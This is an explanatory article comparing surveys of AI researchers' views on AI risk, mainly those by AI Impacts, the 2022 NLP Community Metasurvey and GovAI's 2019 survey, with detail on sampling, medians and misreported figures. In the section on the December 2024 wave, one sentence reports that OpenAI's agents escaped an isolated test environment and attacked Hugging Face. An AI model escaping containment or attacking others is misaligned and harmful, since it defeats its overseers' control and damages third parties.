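# What different groups of AI researchers think about AI risk

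## Whom surveys of AI researchers ask, and the figures others are compared with

Surveys of AI researchers collect the opinions of people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) on how the technology will develop and what harm it could do, from deepfakes and lost jobs to human extinction. Most of the extinction figures in public debate come from one series of surveys that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. Other teams have surveyed other groups, including specialists in natural language processing (building systems that handle human language), broad samples of AI researchers, and governance experts. Their results can seem to contradict the AI Impacts figures when the teams asked different people different questions.

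Every survey starts from a sampling frame, the list from which its organisers draw the people they invite. For the AI Impacts survey of 2023, the list consisted of people who had published in 2022 at one of six conferences and journals and whose email addresses the team could find. It left out engineers who train models at companies but publish nothing, and lawyers who work full time on AI policy but don't write technical papers. The response rate is the share of those invited who answer. A low rate does little harm unless the people who answer think differently from those who don't. That difference causes nonresponse bias, which a larger sample does not fix.

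Surveys define "AI researchers" differently, so the populations they sample overlap only in part. AI Impacts required a peer-reviewed paper at a leading venue. The news site Cybernews, whose October 2026 survey is reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, accepted anyone who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, mixed AI researchers with policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists in a group of 272 experts from 37 countries, according to *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* in the trade publication IDM. That study used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then revise their answers, so the final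 ratings are not independent of one another.

Some groups have no sampling frame. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. Such interviews show what some insiders believe but not how common those beliefs are.

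How a survey team summarises the answers matters nearly as much as whom it asks. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same values that AI Impacts obtained from 1,321 researchers in 2023. If the most worried of the five had answered 90%, the mean would have risen to 22.2% and the median would still have been 5%. A mean far above the median suggests that a minority gave very high answers. Both figures are correct, so a writer can make researchers sound calmer by quoting only the median or more alarmed by quoting only the mean.

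### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Grace led all four surveys. In the organization's *FAQ* on the method, she writes that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

In 2016 and 2022, the team invited authors from only two machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2022 it wrote to a random half of those who had published there the year before. For 2023 it added the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). The usual benchmark can therefore be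 described as the opinion of NeurIPS and ICML authors only when it comes from a survey before 2023.

The wider sampling frame could have made the results harder to compare with earlier waves if the added researchers had held different views. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample with the full sample on a number of questions and found very similar opinions.

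In 2023, the team collected about 21,800 names from publications and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. It offered one pilot group $50 for taking part and another nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The invitations described the topic only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with a particular interest in it. The survey closed on 24 October, after two weeks. By then 1,607 addresses had bounced and 2,778 people had responded, or 15% of the 18,459 working addresses.

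Few questions went to all of them. To keep the survey short, the team assigned many questions at random to part of the sample, and each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version, which about half received, asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction", or of a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents must have said 19% or more. (A version about losing control of AI systems had a median of 10%, and one limited to the next 100 years had a median of 5%.)

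In 2022, 149 people answered the same general question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%. The estimate changed very little in 2023, when the sample was almost nine times as large. The median for the loss-of-control version was also 10% in 2022, when 162 people answered it. If one article cites 5% and another cites 10%, they may be reporting answers to two questions from the same survey.

Grace and colleagues put a broader question to nearly everyone. It asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the latter. The 2,704 people who answered in 2023 gave extremely bad outcomes a median of 5% and a mean of 9%,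 down from a mean of 14% in 2022. Of these respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, as did 57.8% of all respondents.

About 70% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, meaning research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems. They were more divided on which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 35% choosing slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

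### The wave of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the latest wave of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its own page confirms the 1,580 respondents but gives no risk estimates. The estimates come from press accounts, chiefly that of Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, and should be treated as unchecked until they are compared with the paper.

According to Portfolio, the team invited researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 people answered, with a mean of 18.2%; 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania also reports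 a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, but it says that 1,489 people answered "the question" without mentioning that there were three versions. Fewer people must have seen the general wording, but neither outlet gives the number.

Opinion changed less than the doubling of the median suggests, since the mean rose by only about two points. If people tend to answer in round numbers, with many at 5% and many at 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half answer 10% or more. That share was 51% across the three versions in 2024, and between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the version. So a modest shift is enough to double the median, and some of that shift may come from a change in who responded.

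The 2023 survey's total of 2,778 counts every response, while the 2024 survey's 1,580 counts only those left after screening. The 2024 total before screening, 2,052, is a closer comparison. The response rates may also be calculated on different bases. The 15% reported for 2023 excludes addresses that bounced. With all 20,066 addresses included, it would have been just under 14%, compared with 10% in 2024, so participation fell on either basis. AI Impacts calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but its own figure for 2023 is higher.

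On other questions, the 2024 respondents resembled those of 2023, except on timing. Portfolio reports that 72% wanted more safety research, and that 34% favored a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The aggregate forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, five years earlier than the 2023 forecast and almost two decades earlier than the forecasts of 2016 and 2022.

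The data were more than 18 months old when they were published. The respondents answered well before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and before the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported a slower pace. Conference authors' views since those events are unknown.

### How others use the benchmark

Researchers who study other groups mostly compare their results with the 2023 wave. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard University an adapted version of the general question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, which the paper compares with the AI researchers' 16.2%. The comparison is loose, as the paper acknowledges, because the audience was self-selected, the answers came in bands, the wording had changed and more than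 two years had passed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the question and compared their answers with those of the same 1,321 researchers, although the results from December 2024 were public by then.

The newer number has begun to take over in public debate. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI built with current methods would end in catastrophe, described the median view of the surveyed researchers as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The figure fits the 2024 median, though the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The 10% figure, cited with its date, is the one to use for the most recent opinion of conference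 authors, but the 2023 wave is still the better choice when readers need to be able to inspect the method and full results.

### The surveys side by side

Surveys by other teams cover some of what AI Impacts leaves out. Longterm Wiki lists a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers by Zhang and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers by Michael and colleagues. Portfolio mentions another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included an open question about their main concern.

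In the table, an extinction question asks for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, a plausibility question asks only whether a catastrophe is plausible, and a top-concern question asks what worries people most. A meta-question asks respondents to predict how others will answer. A dash marks a detail missing from that row's source. The 2022 response rate is a lower bound, inferred from Grace and colleagues' statement that invitations went to more than three times as many people in 2023 as in 2022.

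| Survey and source | Population | Fieldwork | Respondents | Response rate | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, first wave (AI Impacts) | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2016 | 352 | – | Forecast dates, probabilities, multiple choice |
| GovAI (Longterm Wiki) | Machine learning researchers | 2019 | – | – | – |
| Michael and colleagues (Longterm Wiki) | Natural language processing researchers | 2022 | – | – | Plausibility question, meta-questions |
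| AI Impacts, second wave (Grace and colleagues) | Random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | About August 2022 | 738 | Above 11% | Extinction question in two versions, forecasts |
| AI Impacts, third wave (Grace and colleagues) | 2022 authors at six venues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Extinction question in three versions, forecasts, ratings of concern |
| AI Impacts, fourth wave (Portfolio) | 2023 authors at the same six venues | December 2024 | 2,052, of whom 1,580 analysed | 10% | Extinction question in three versions, forecasts, ratings of concern |
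| Survey with an open question (Portfolio) | AI researchers | – | More than 4,000 | – | Top-concern question |
| MIT Delphi study (IDM) | AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists | Late 2025, three rounds | 272 | – | Probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, severity ratings, top-concern question |
| Cybernews (Playtech) | People who published or contributed to AI papers, preprints included | 1–9 October 2026 | 103 | – | Multiple choice, including a plausibility question |

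## The 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers

In May and June 2022, Julian Michael of New York University and ten colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether they agreed with 32 disputed statements about their field. Most of the statements were on topics that had little to do with danger, such as whether language models understand language and whether companies have too much influence on research. One said it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, and 36% of those who took a side agreed. Several news sites reported that figure, which changed as it was repeated.

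The project's name, the NLP Community Metasurvey, refers to its second set of questions, which asked respondents to predict how their colleagues would answer. The team took the idea from the PhilPapers Surveys, which do the same with philosophers. The team reported the results first in a preprint (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) and then in a peer-reviewed conference paper (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023), both titled *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Both use the same answers, which respondents gave before ChatGPT was released, when the language models under discussion were GPT-3 and Google's PaLM.

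### Who took part

The team wanted the views of active researchers, which it defined as people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the five conferences and two journals that make up the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). By its count, 6,323 people qualified.

Michael and his colleagues put the survey on a website, opened it to anyone doing NLP research and advertised it, whereas AI Impacts sends invitations to a list of authors. They emailed the ACL's members, posted on Twitter and in Slack channels, and handed out flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. To reach more senior people, they personally invited 568 authors who had published at least eight qualifying papers. They also used WeChat to reach researchers in China. For each completed survey, they gave $10 to a non-profit of the respondent's choice.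 Twitter brought in the most respondents (37%), followed by the email to ACL members (21%) and other mailing lists and messaging channels (19%). The survey has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the advertisements.

Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 (68%) reported at least two qualifying papers. Michael and colleagues base all their published results, including the 36%, on this group. The 327 are about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and US residents are over-represented among them.

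### What the 36% measures

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. The team left out a neutral option so that people would consider which side they were on. It told respondents to choose one of the weak answers even if they leaned only slightly, and gave "depends, leaning negative" as an example of a weak disagreement. People who could not choose could answer that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little about the issue, or that they preferred not to say.

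The catastrophe statement called it "plausible" that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could, before the century ends, lead to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The 36% includes both respondents who agreed and those who weakly agreed. It is a share of only the people who took a side, so it excludes anyone who chose one of the three options for not taking a side.

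How much difference this makes depends on how many people opted out, which was fewer than 20% for every statement in the survey. The 36% figure for the catastrophe statement therefore represents between about 94 people (29% of the 327), if nearly 20% opted out, and about 118, if nobody did.

Michael and colleagues warn that their answer scale pushes undecided people to one side, so their totals probably include many who don't hold the opinion strongly. They also concede that, in the statement about a global catastrophe, some respondents may have read "plausible" as possible and others as likely.

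### Optimism about the field

The same respondents were very positive about their own work. The table lists the catastrophe statement and others from the survey, in shortened wording. For each, it gives the share of respondents who agreed and the average share they predicted would agree. All figures come from Michael and colleagues. Two statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. The team told respondents to use whichever definition they preferred.

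| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| NLP research has had a positive impact on the world | 89% | 73% |
| NLP research will have a positive impact in the future | 87% | 71% |
| Automation through AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| It is unethical to release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways | 59% | 57% |
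| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

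Twice as many respondents thought AI could plausibly cause an upheaval like the Industrial Revolution as thought it could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Of all respondents, 23% thought revolutionary change was plausible but did not think AGI should be a priority. Answers to the two statements about AGI were more closely related. Of those who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% also saw recent work as a step towards it, compared with 37% of those who did not.

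Another 23% (the match is a coincidence) agreed both that NLP research will do good in future and that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Readers can check this figure in the appendix of the 2023 paper, because the main text cites the wrong statement numbers for it. Of those who expected NLP research to do good, 32% thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who expected it not to. But the optimists made up 87% of those who gave an opinion on this, so most of the people who thought a catastrophe plausible were also optimists.

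If 87% are optimists and 32% of them think a catastrophe plausible, about 28% should hold both views, but the reported figure is 23%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the 23% is a share of all respondents, including people who took no side on one of the two statements.

Michael and colleagues offer two explanations for this combination of views. Many respondents may not have taken "plausible" to mean likely, so they could expect a good outcome while admitting that a terrible one could happen. Or they may have thought the possible benefits large enough to outweigh the risk. A simpler possibility is that respondents were judging different things, since one statement concerns NLP research, such as work on translation or search, and the other concerns any AI or machine learning system, including one that controls weapons. Someone could consistently expect good from the former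 and fear the latter.

### What respondents objected to

In optional comments, many respondents criticised the statement about catastrophe. Some wrote that the comparison to "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude from this that 36% is an underestimate of how many respondents are seriously concerned about the negative impacts of AI.

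The inference is sound for negative impacts in general. A researcher who expects AI to cause many deaths, but fewer than a nuclear war would, had good reason to disagree with the statement and is still seriously concerned. But the inference doesn't show that more than 36% found a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible. The comments came from people who rejected the statement because of its scale, so the survey correctly counted them as disagreeing. The weak answers and the loose meaning of "plausible" could also have raised the figure, so it is hard to tell whether 36% is too low or too high as a measure of serious worry about disasters of that size.

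Other respondents disliked the word "decisions". They thought people should not discuss AI systems as if they had the agency to decide anything, because every such decision results from human choices about training data, model design, testing and deployment. A researcher with this view might disagree with the statement, or call it ill-posed, and still believe that careless use of AI could cause a disaster.

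The comments also show that people had different events in mind. Some dismissed the idea that AI could start a nuclear war because they thought nobody would ever give it the "big red button". Others thought that if international tensions were high enough, a mistake by a system with only a minor advisory role could be catastrophic. Both groups seem to have thought the statement was about nuclear war, although it mentioned nuclear war only to indicate how bad the catastrophe would be. An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control would also have counted. The team did not ask how respondents thought a catastrophe might happen, so the results don't show how many of the 36% feared machines that pursue their own goals and how many feared ordinary errors in dangerous settings.

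Michael and his colleagues tried to catch such problems before the survey opened. They tested it on about 26 people in six rounds, asked them which statements seemed leading or unclear, and changed the wording in response. They also considered showing some respondents negated versions of the statements, a common way to check whether phrasing affects the answers, but decided that this would complicate the analysis too much. They suggest reading all the results as a mixture of belief and signalling, since a person may agree with a statement partly because they believe it and partly because agreeing places them in, or outside, a camp they recognise.

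### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

After each group of statements, respondents predicted what percentage of the target population would agree or weakly agree with each statement, again counting only people who take a side. They chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. The team used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages, so a prediction of 20–40% counted as 30%.

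On average, respondents predicted that 37% would agree that a catastrophe was plausible, and 36% did. Their predictions for the two AGI statements were just as close. Michael and colleagues describe the importance of AGI as a known controversy, meaning that researchers disagree about it and know that they do.

Respondents' predictions were much less accurate on other questions. The largest error concerned scaling, the approach of giving existing methods more data and computing power. Respondents predicted that 47% would expect scaling to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. They underestimated their colleagues' optimism about the field by 16 percentage points. They also underestimated belief in revolutionary change, which 73% found plausible. On average, respondents had expected close to an even split.

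The close match for catastrophe should be read with caution, because an average can be right even when most individual guesses are wrong, if the errors cancel out. Michael and colleagues grouped respondents by how confident they were in their predictions, and found average errors of 18.5 percentage points in the most accurate group and 20.9 in the least accurate, which was also the most confident. People who are unsure also tend to guess near the middle. Across all 32 statements, agreement ranged from 17% to 89%, but average predictions ranged only from 35% to 73%. The catastrophe statement's 36% agreement was therefore close to the lowest average prediction for any statement. Respondents still correctly placed it among the least popular views in the survey, with only three statements receiving a lower average prediction.

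Vague words like "plausible" affect both respondents' answers and their predictions of how others would answer, so Michael and colleagues consider the gap between the two more meaningful than either percentage. They also mention research by Dražen Prelec and others on "surprisingly popular" answers. When only a well-informed minority knows a fact, the correct answer is often the one that more people give than respondents predicted. Here, that rule would favour the view that revolutionary change is plausible. It wouldn't favour either side on catastrophe, where the actual and predicted percentages are within a point of each other. The team warns that the rule has a mixed record with predictions about the future, and that a vote among NLP researchers may not be a reliable forecast.

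### Which opinions went together

The team also used rank correlations to examine which answers tended to come from the same people. These correlations run from −1, when people who agree more with one statement always agree less with the other, to +1, when people who agree more with one always agree more with the other. The four statements on AGI and major risks were all positively correlated with one another. People who thought AGI was important, or who saw recent work as progress towards it, were more likely than others to find a catastrophe plausible.

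These results fit the usual view that people fear AI because they expect it to become powerful, but a principal component analysis complicates that view. This method finds sets of answers that vary together across many questions. Each set, called a component, accounts for some share of the differences between respondents, and each answer has a loading that measures how strongly it belongs to that component. Michael and his colleagues converted the answers to numbers from −1 for disagreement to +1 for agreement, with 0 for those who took no side, and added details such as gender, job and country. They then gave informal names to the four components that accounted for the largest shares of the differences.

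The largest factor, "Scaling Maximalism", accounts for 11.7% of the differences in responses. It combines the belief that language models understand language with less worry about the field's focus on scale. The next largest, "Concern about Fast Progress", accounts for 5.5%. It loads most strongly on the importance of AGI (+0.48) and progress towards it (+0.38), and less strongly on belief in revolutionary change (+0.24).

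The catastrophe statement is not among the five strongest loadings of either component, but it has a loading of +0.25 on another, which the team calls "Deep Learning Pessimism". The strongest loadings on that component are for the opinions that most research on building explainable models is on the wrong track (+0.33), that most research on interpreting opaque models is too (+0.32), and that most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value (+0.28). The component also includes doubt that NLP will have a good effect in future.

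Some respondents seem to have thought a catastrophe was plausible while also having a low opinion of the research around them. That makes sense if they feared unreliable systems more than powerful ones. Someone who thinks that researchers cannot explain what their models do, and that much of the field's published work is poor, has reason to worry about letting those models make important decisions, whether or not AGI is near. But the survey did not collect respondents' reasons, so this is only an interpretation.

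The pattern is too weak to divide the field into camps. "Deep Learning Pessimism" accounts for only 5.2% of the differences between respondents, and the first eight components together account for 41.1%. Michael and colleagues say the clusters are probably not very useful for reasoning about an individual's beliefs. Still, the analysis suggests that concern about catastrophe extended beyond people excited by large language models to some of the field's harshest critics.

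### Women and underrepresented minorities

Among women, 46% agreed that a catastrophe was plausible, a higher share than in the sample as a whole. Agreement was 53% among respondents who considered themselves members of an underrepresented minority in NLP, one of the few groups in which a majority agreed. If every group gave an opinion at about the same rate, agreement was roughly 33% among respondents other than women and roughly 30% among those who did not report belonging to a minority.

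Both groups are small, with 81 women and 85 members of minorities. Even in a random sample of that size, percentages could easily be off by ten points in either direction. The groups may also overlap, because a woman could count herself among the underrepresented in NLP, so the two results can't be treated as independent evidence. Michael and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant, but the correlation between belonging to a minority and agreeing with the catastrophe statement is weak, at 0.19. No personal characteristic had a correlation stronger than 0.25 with any answer in the survey, and opinions varied more within groups than between them.

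Michael and colleagues suggest that the higher figures reflect pessimism about society's ability to manage dangerous technology, perhaps because existing technology has harmed these groups disproportionately. In the preprint, they also raise the possibility that members of minorities expect powerful AI to hurt them more than others, or sooner. The survey didn't test these explanations, but some other answers fit them. Women were more likely than men to say that releasing easily misused systems is unethical (74% against 53%) and that the carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern (78% against 51%), while men were more confident that NLP will do good in future. The difference in views on catastrophe could therefore be part of a broader difference in concern about harm from technology.

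The gender balance of the respondents probably did little to distort the overall result. Women made up 25% of respondents and 24% of attendees at the ACL's 2017 conference, the most recent event for which the survey team had figures.

### How the 36% was retold

Among 327 recently published NLP researchers surveyed in mid-2022, 36% of those who took a side agreed or weakly agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Most retellings omit some of these details, and the meaning changes depending on which ones.

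The most common mistake in citing the survey is misstating the number of people. In a passage that Bausch (2023) quotes on his blog, Samuel Bowman, one of the survey's authors, refers to 36% of a sample of 480 researchers. That would be 173 people, but the actual number was at most about 118. The percentage and the wording of the statement are correct, but a reader would think the sample was nearly 50% larger than it was.

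IT-Online, a South African technology site, also begins with the 480 respondents, but adds that 68% of them had published the required papers and that the 36% includes weak agreement. It then misquotes the statement, replacing "plausible" with "possible", which makes the researchers sound less worried than they were. The misquote implies that the other 64% ruled out a catastrophe, when many of them may have thought it possible but too unlikely to call plausible.

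Most of the other changes make the result more alarming. The headline of Improve the News' *Survey* says that 36% of researchers "fear" a nuclear-level catastrophe, and one of the two opposing commentaries below it describes a third of researchers as "warning" about one. Respondents had only agreed on an anonymous form, some only weakly, that such a catastrophe was plausible, which doesn't mean that they feared it or were warning anyone. IFLScience opens by saying that around a third of researchers working in AI believe it could cause such a catastrophe. The article does explain whom the team surveyed, but most AI researchers work outside natural language processing and did not take part.

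The statement on regulation was also misreported. IT-Online and Improve the News both report that only 41% thought governments should regulate AI, and contrast this with the fear of catastrophe, but the statement was about NLP systems. Several respondents asked whether it meant special rules for NLP or included general laws on matters such as data privacy. A researcher could want strict rules for AI in weapons or medicine and see no need for a law on translation software.

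### Opinion since 2022

The survey is now more than four years old. When the peer-reviewed version appeared in 2023, Michael and colleagues wondered how opinions had changed, because other researchers had since argued that GPT-4 was a step towards AGI. They added no new responses, so the 36% figure predates ChatGPT.

More recent surveys cannot replace the 2022 survey. The AI Impacts surveys used a different question and sampled authors from general AI and machine learning venues, so comparing their results with the 36% cannot show that alarm has grown. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from Forecasting Research, describes the ninth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which comes closer to the subject of the 2022 statement. AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) estimated the probability that AI will directly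 cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. That threshold is more precise than a comparison with nuclear war, but the panel does not single out NLP researchers.

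## GovAI's surveys of machine learning researchers

In September and October 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the conferences AI Impacts had used for its first survey. GovAI therefore put new questions to the same population. Most of the questions on risk concerned specific problems, such as biased algorithms and unsafe cars. One mentioned human extinction, as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

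The team published the results in two papers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) covers governance and safety research, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) covers the forecasts. Both papers use the same survey, so the forecasts were made before 2022. GovAI does not appear to have published a later wave.

### Design and response

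GovAI emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. The others had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey, and GovAI included them to see whether their forecasts had changed. The GovAI survey also repeated several questions from the 2016 survey. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who worked on the GovAI survey, had co-written the paper on the earlier one. GovAI gave a $250 gift card to one in ten respondents, chosen by lottery.

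The forecasting paper gives different totals, with 524 replies from 2,652 newly invited authors (20%) and another 84 from the 352 people contacted again. The governance paper includes the people from 2016 in the 524, so the two counts conflict. Some answers date from March 2020, when the team sent out a corrected survey because a technical error had left questions out of some copies.

To check for response bias, the team compared public information on the respondents and a random sample of 446 nonrespondents. The respondents had fewer citations and were more likely to work in academia. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying response bias, though this check can't show whether nonrespondents held different opinions.

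### Thirteen issues for companies and governments

The team asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to "carefully manage" certain issues over the next ten years. Each respondent rated five issues, drawn at random from a list of 13, on a slider from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Each issue received 147 to 179 ratings. A 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults had included similar questions, so the governance paper can compare the average ratings of researchers and the public.

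| Issue, shortened | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 | 2.53 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 |
| Critical AI system failure | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Fake and harmful online content | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Accuracy of medical diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 |
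| Cyber attacks | 2.40 | 2.59 |
| Value alignment | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Unemployment caused by automation | 2.27 | 2.50 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.18 | 2.54 |
| Competition between the US and China | 1.77 | 2.52 |

Critical system failure came third among researchers and value alignment tenth. Only 0.19 points separate the top nine issues, and each average has a standard error of about 0.05, so the exact order near the top means little. Value alignment's lower position is firmer. In a regression that accounts for each person having rated several issues, it scored significantly lower than the safety of autonomous vehicles. (The caption gives critical system failure as the baseline for this comparison, but the coefficients show that it was autonomous vehicles.)

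Neither issue is a good measure of concern about extinction. The examples of a critical failure were a regional power cut lasting several days and a trillion-dollar market crash. The value alignment item was about making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", which includes keeping a chatbot from being offensive as well as keeping a machine from escaping human control. A researcher who feared extinction in 2060 might also have thought there would be little for governments to manage by 2029. The average of 2.35 still lies between "somewhat important" and "very important", so respondents didn't dismiss the issue.

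The public rated value alignment 0.20 points higher than researchers did, and critical failure 0.10 points lower. Of the 13 issues, the public ranked value alignment sixth and critical failure last, but its average ratings all lie within 0.15 points of one another. The widest gap between the public and researchers was on competition between the US and China. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have thought the risk was real but doubted that companies and governments could reduce it by managing it carefully.

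Men rated the issues about 0.28 points lower than women and people of other genders did, after adjusting for the issue, job, and place of study and work. Women in the natural language processing survey were also more concerned than men about several harms. Men made up 91% of GovAI's respondents, so its averages largely reflect their views.

### Trust, publication and military work

Respondents also rated, from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Scientific associations scored above 2, as did a hypothetical intergovernmental research body modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. The European Union averaged 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were trusted more than most other companies, and Facebook was the least trusted American company. Researchers working in the US gave the US military an average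 of 0.73, while the US public gave it 1.56. These ratings are seven years old, and the ones for companies are an especially poor guide to current opinion.

In the same year, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. GovAI asked whether research institutions should adopt "pre-publication review", meaning a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing any work that might do harm. The discussion would last at least an hour, include the lead and senior authors, and be able to change what they published. When told to consider how much of researchers' time this would take, 59% of respondents agreed, but only 20% strongly agreed.

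Respondents objected most strongly to weapons. 58% strongly opposed researchers in their own country developing lethal autonomous weapons for its military, compared with 6% for military logistics. If their own organisation took on such weapons work, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign. They might not follow through, but the answers show that many researchers strongly objected to a harmful use of AI that does not require machines to escape human control.

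### Long-run effects of human-level AI

The forecasting paper reuses a question from the 2016 AI Impacts survey. The 373 people who answered it divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI on humanity. The median answers were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 27% for one that was good on balance, 16% for a neutral one, 10% for one that was bad on balance and 2% for an extremely bad one, "e.g., human extinction". (The medians add up to 75% because the team calculated each one separately.) The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 7%, so some respondents must have given much more than 2%.

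The 2% is the probability the median respondent gave, not the share of researchers who expected extinction. One sentence in the paper's appendix confuses the two ("2% noting it could lead to human extinction").

The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016 and again in the AI Impacts waves of 2022 and 2023. The 2023 figure is the newest fully documented one to compare with GovAI's. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) mentions GovAI's 2% as an exception and notes that GovAI's question was similar but not identical.

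The main difference was the kind of machine respondents had to imagine. GovAI told its new respondents that human-level machine intelligence would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The AI Impacts definition requires machines to beat people at every task, and someone could reasonably fear such machines more. The people from 2016 received the AI Impacts definition again, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in overall outlook between them and the new respondents.

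Zhang and colleagues are right to call their respondents optimistic on average, but the average can hide substantial fear of the worst outcome. They scored the five outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad, weighted each score by the probability a respondent had given it, and added the results. The average was 0.59 in the 2019 sample, between neutral and good on balance, and 0.52 in the 2016 sample. A respondent who gave 30% to each of the two good outcomes, 20% to the neutral one and 10% to each of the two bad ones would score 0.60, almost the same as the 2019 average, while giving a one-in-ten chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

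About 11% of respondents were so optimistic that they gave zero probability to a neutral or bad outcome, which Zhang and colleagues say could indicate overconfidence.

### What the re-contacted respondents show

GovAI recontacted respondents to the 2016 survey to try to observe directly whether individuals had changed their minds. Comparing averages from two different groups of people can miss such changes, because they can cancel out. Of those who replied, 49 gave forecasts that the team could match to their earlier answers.

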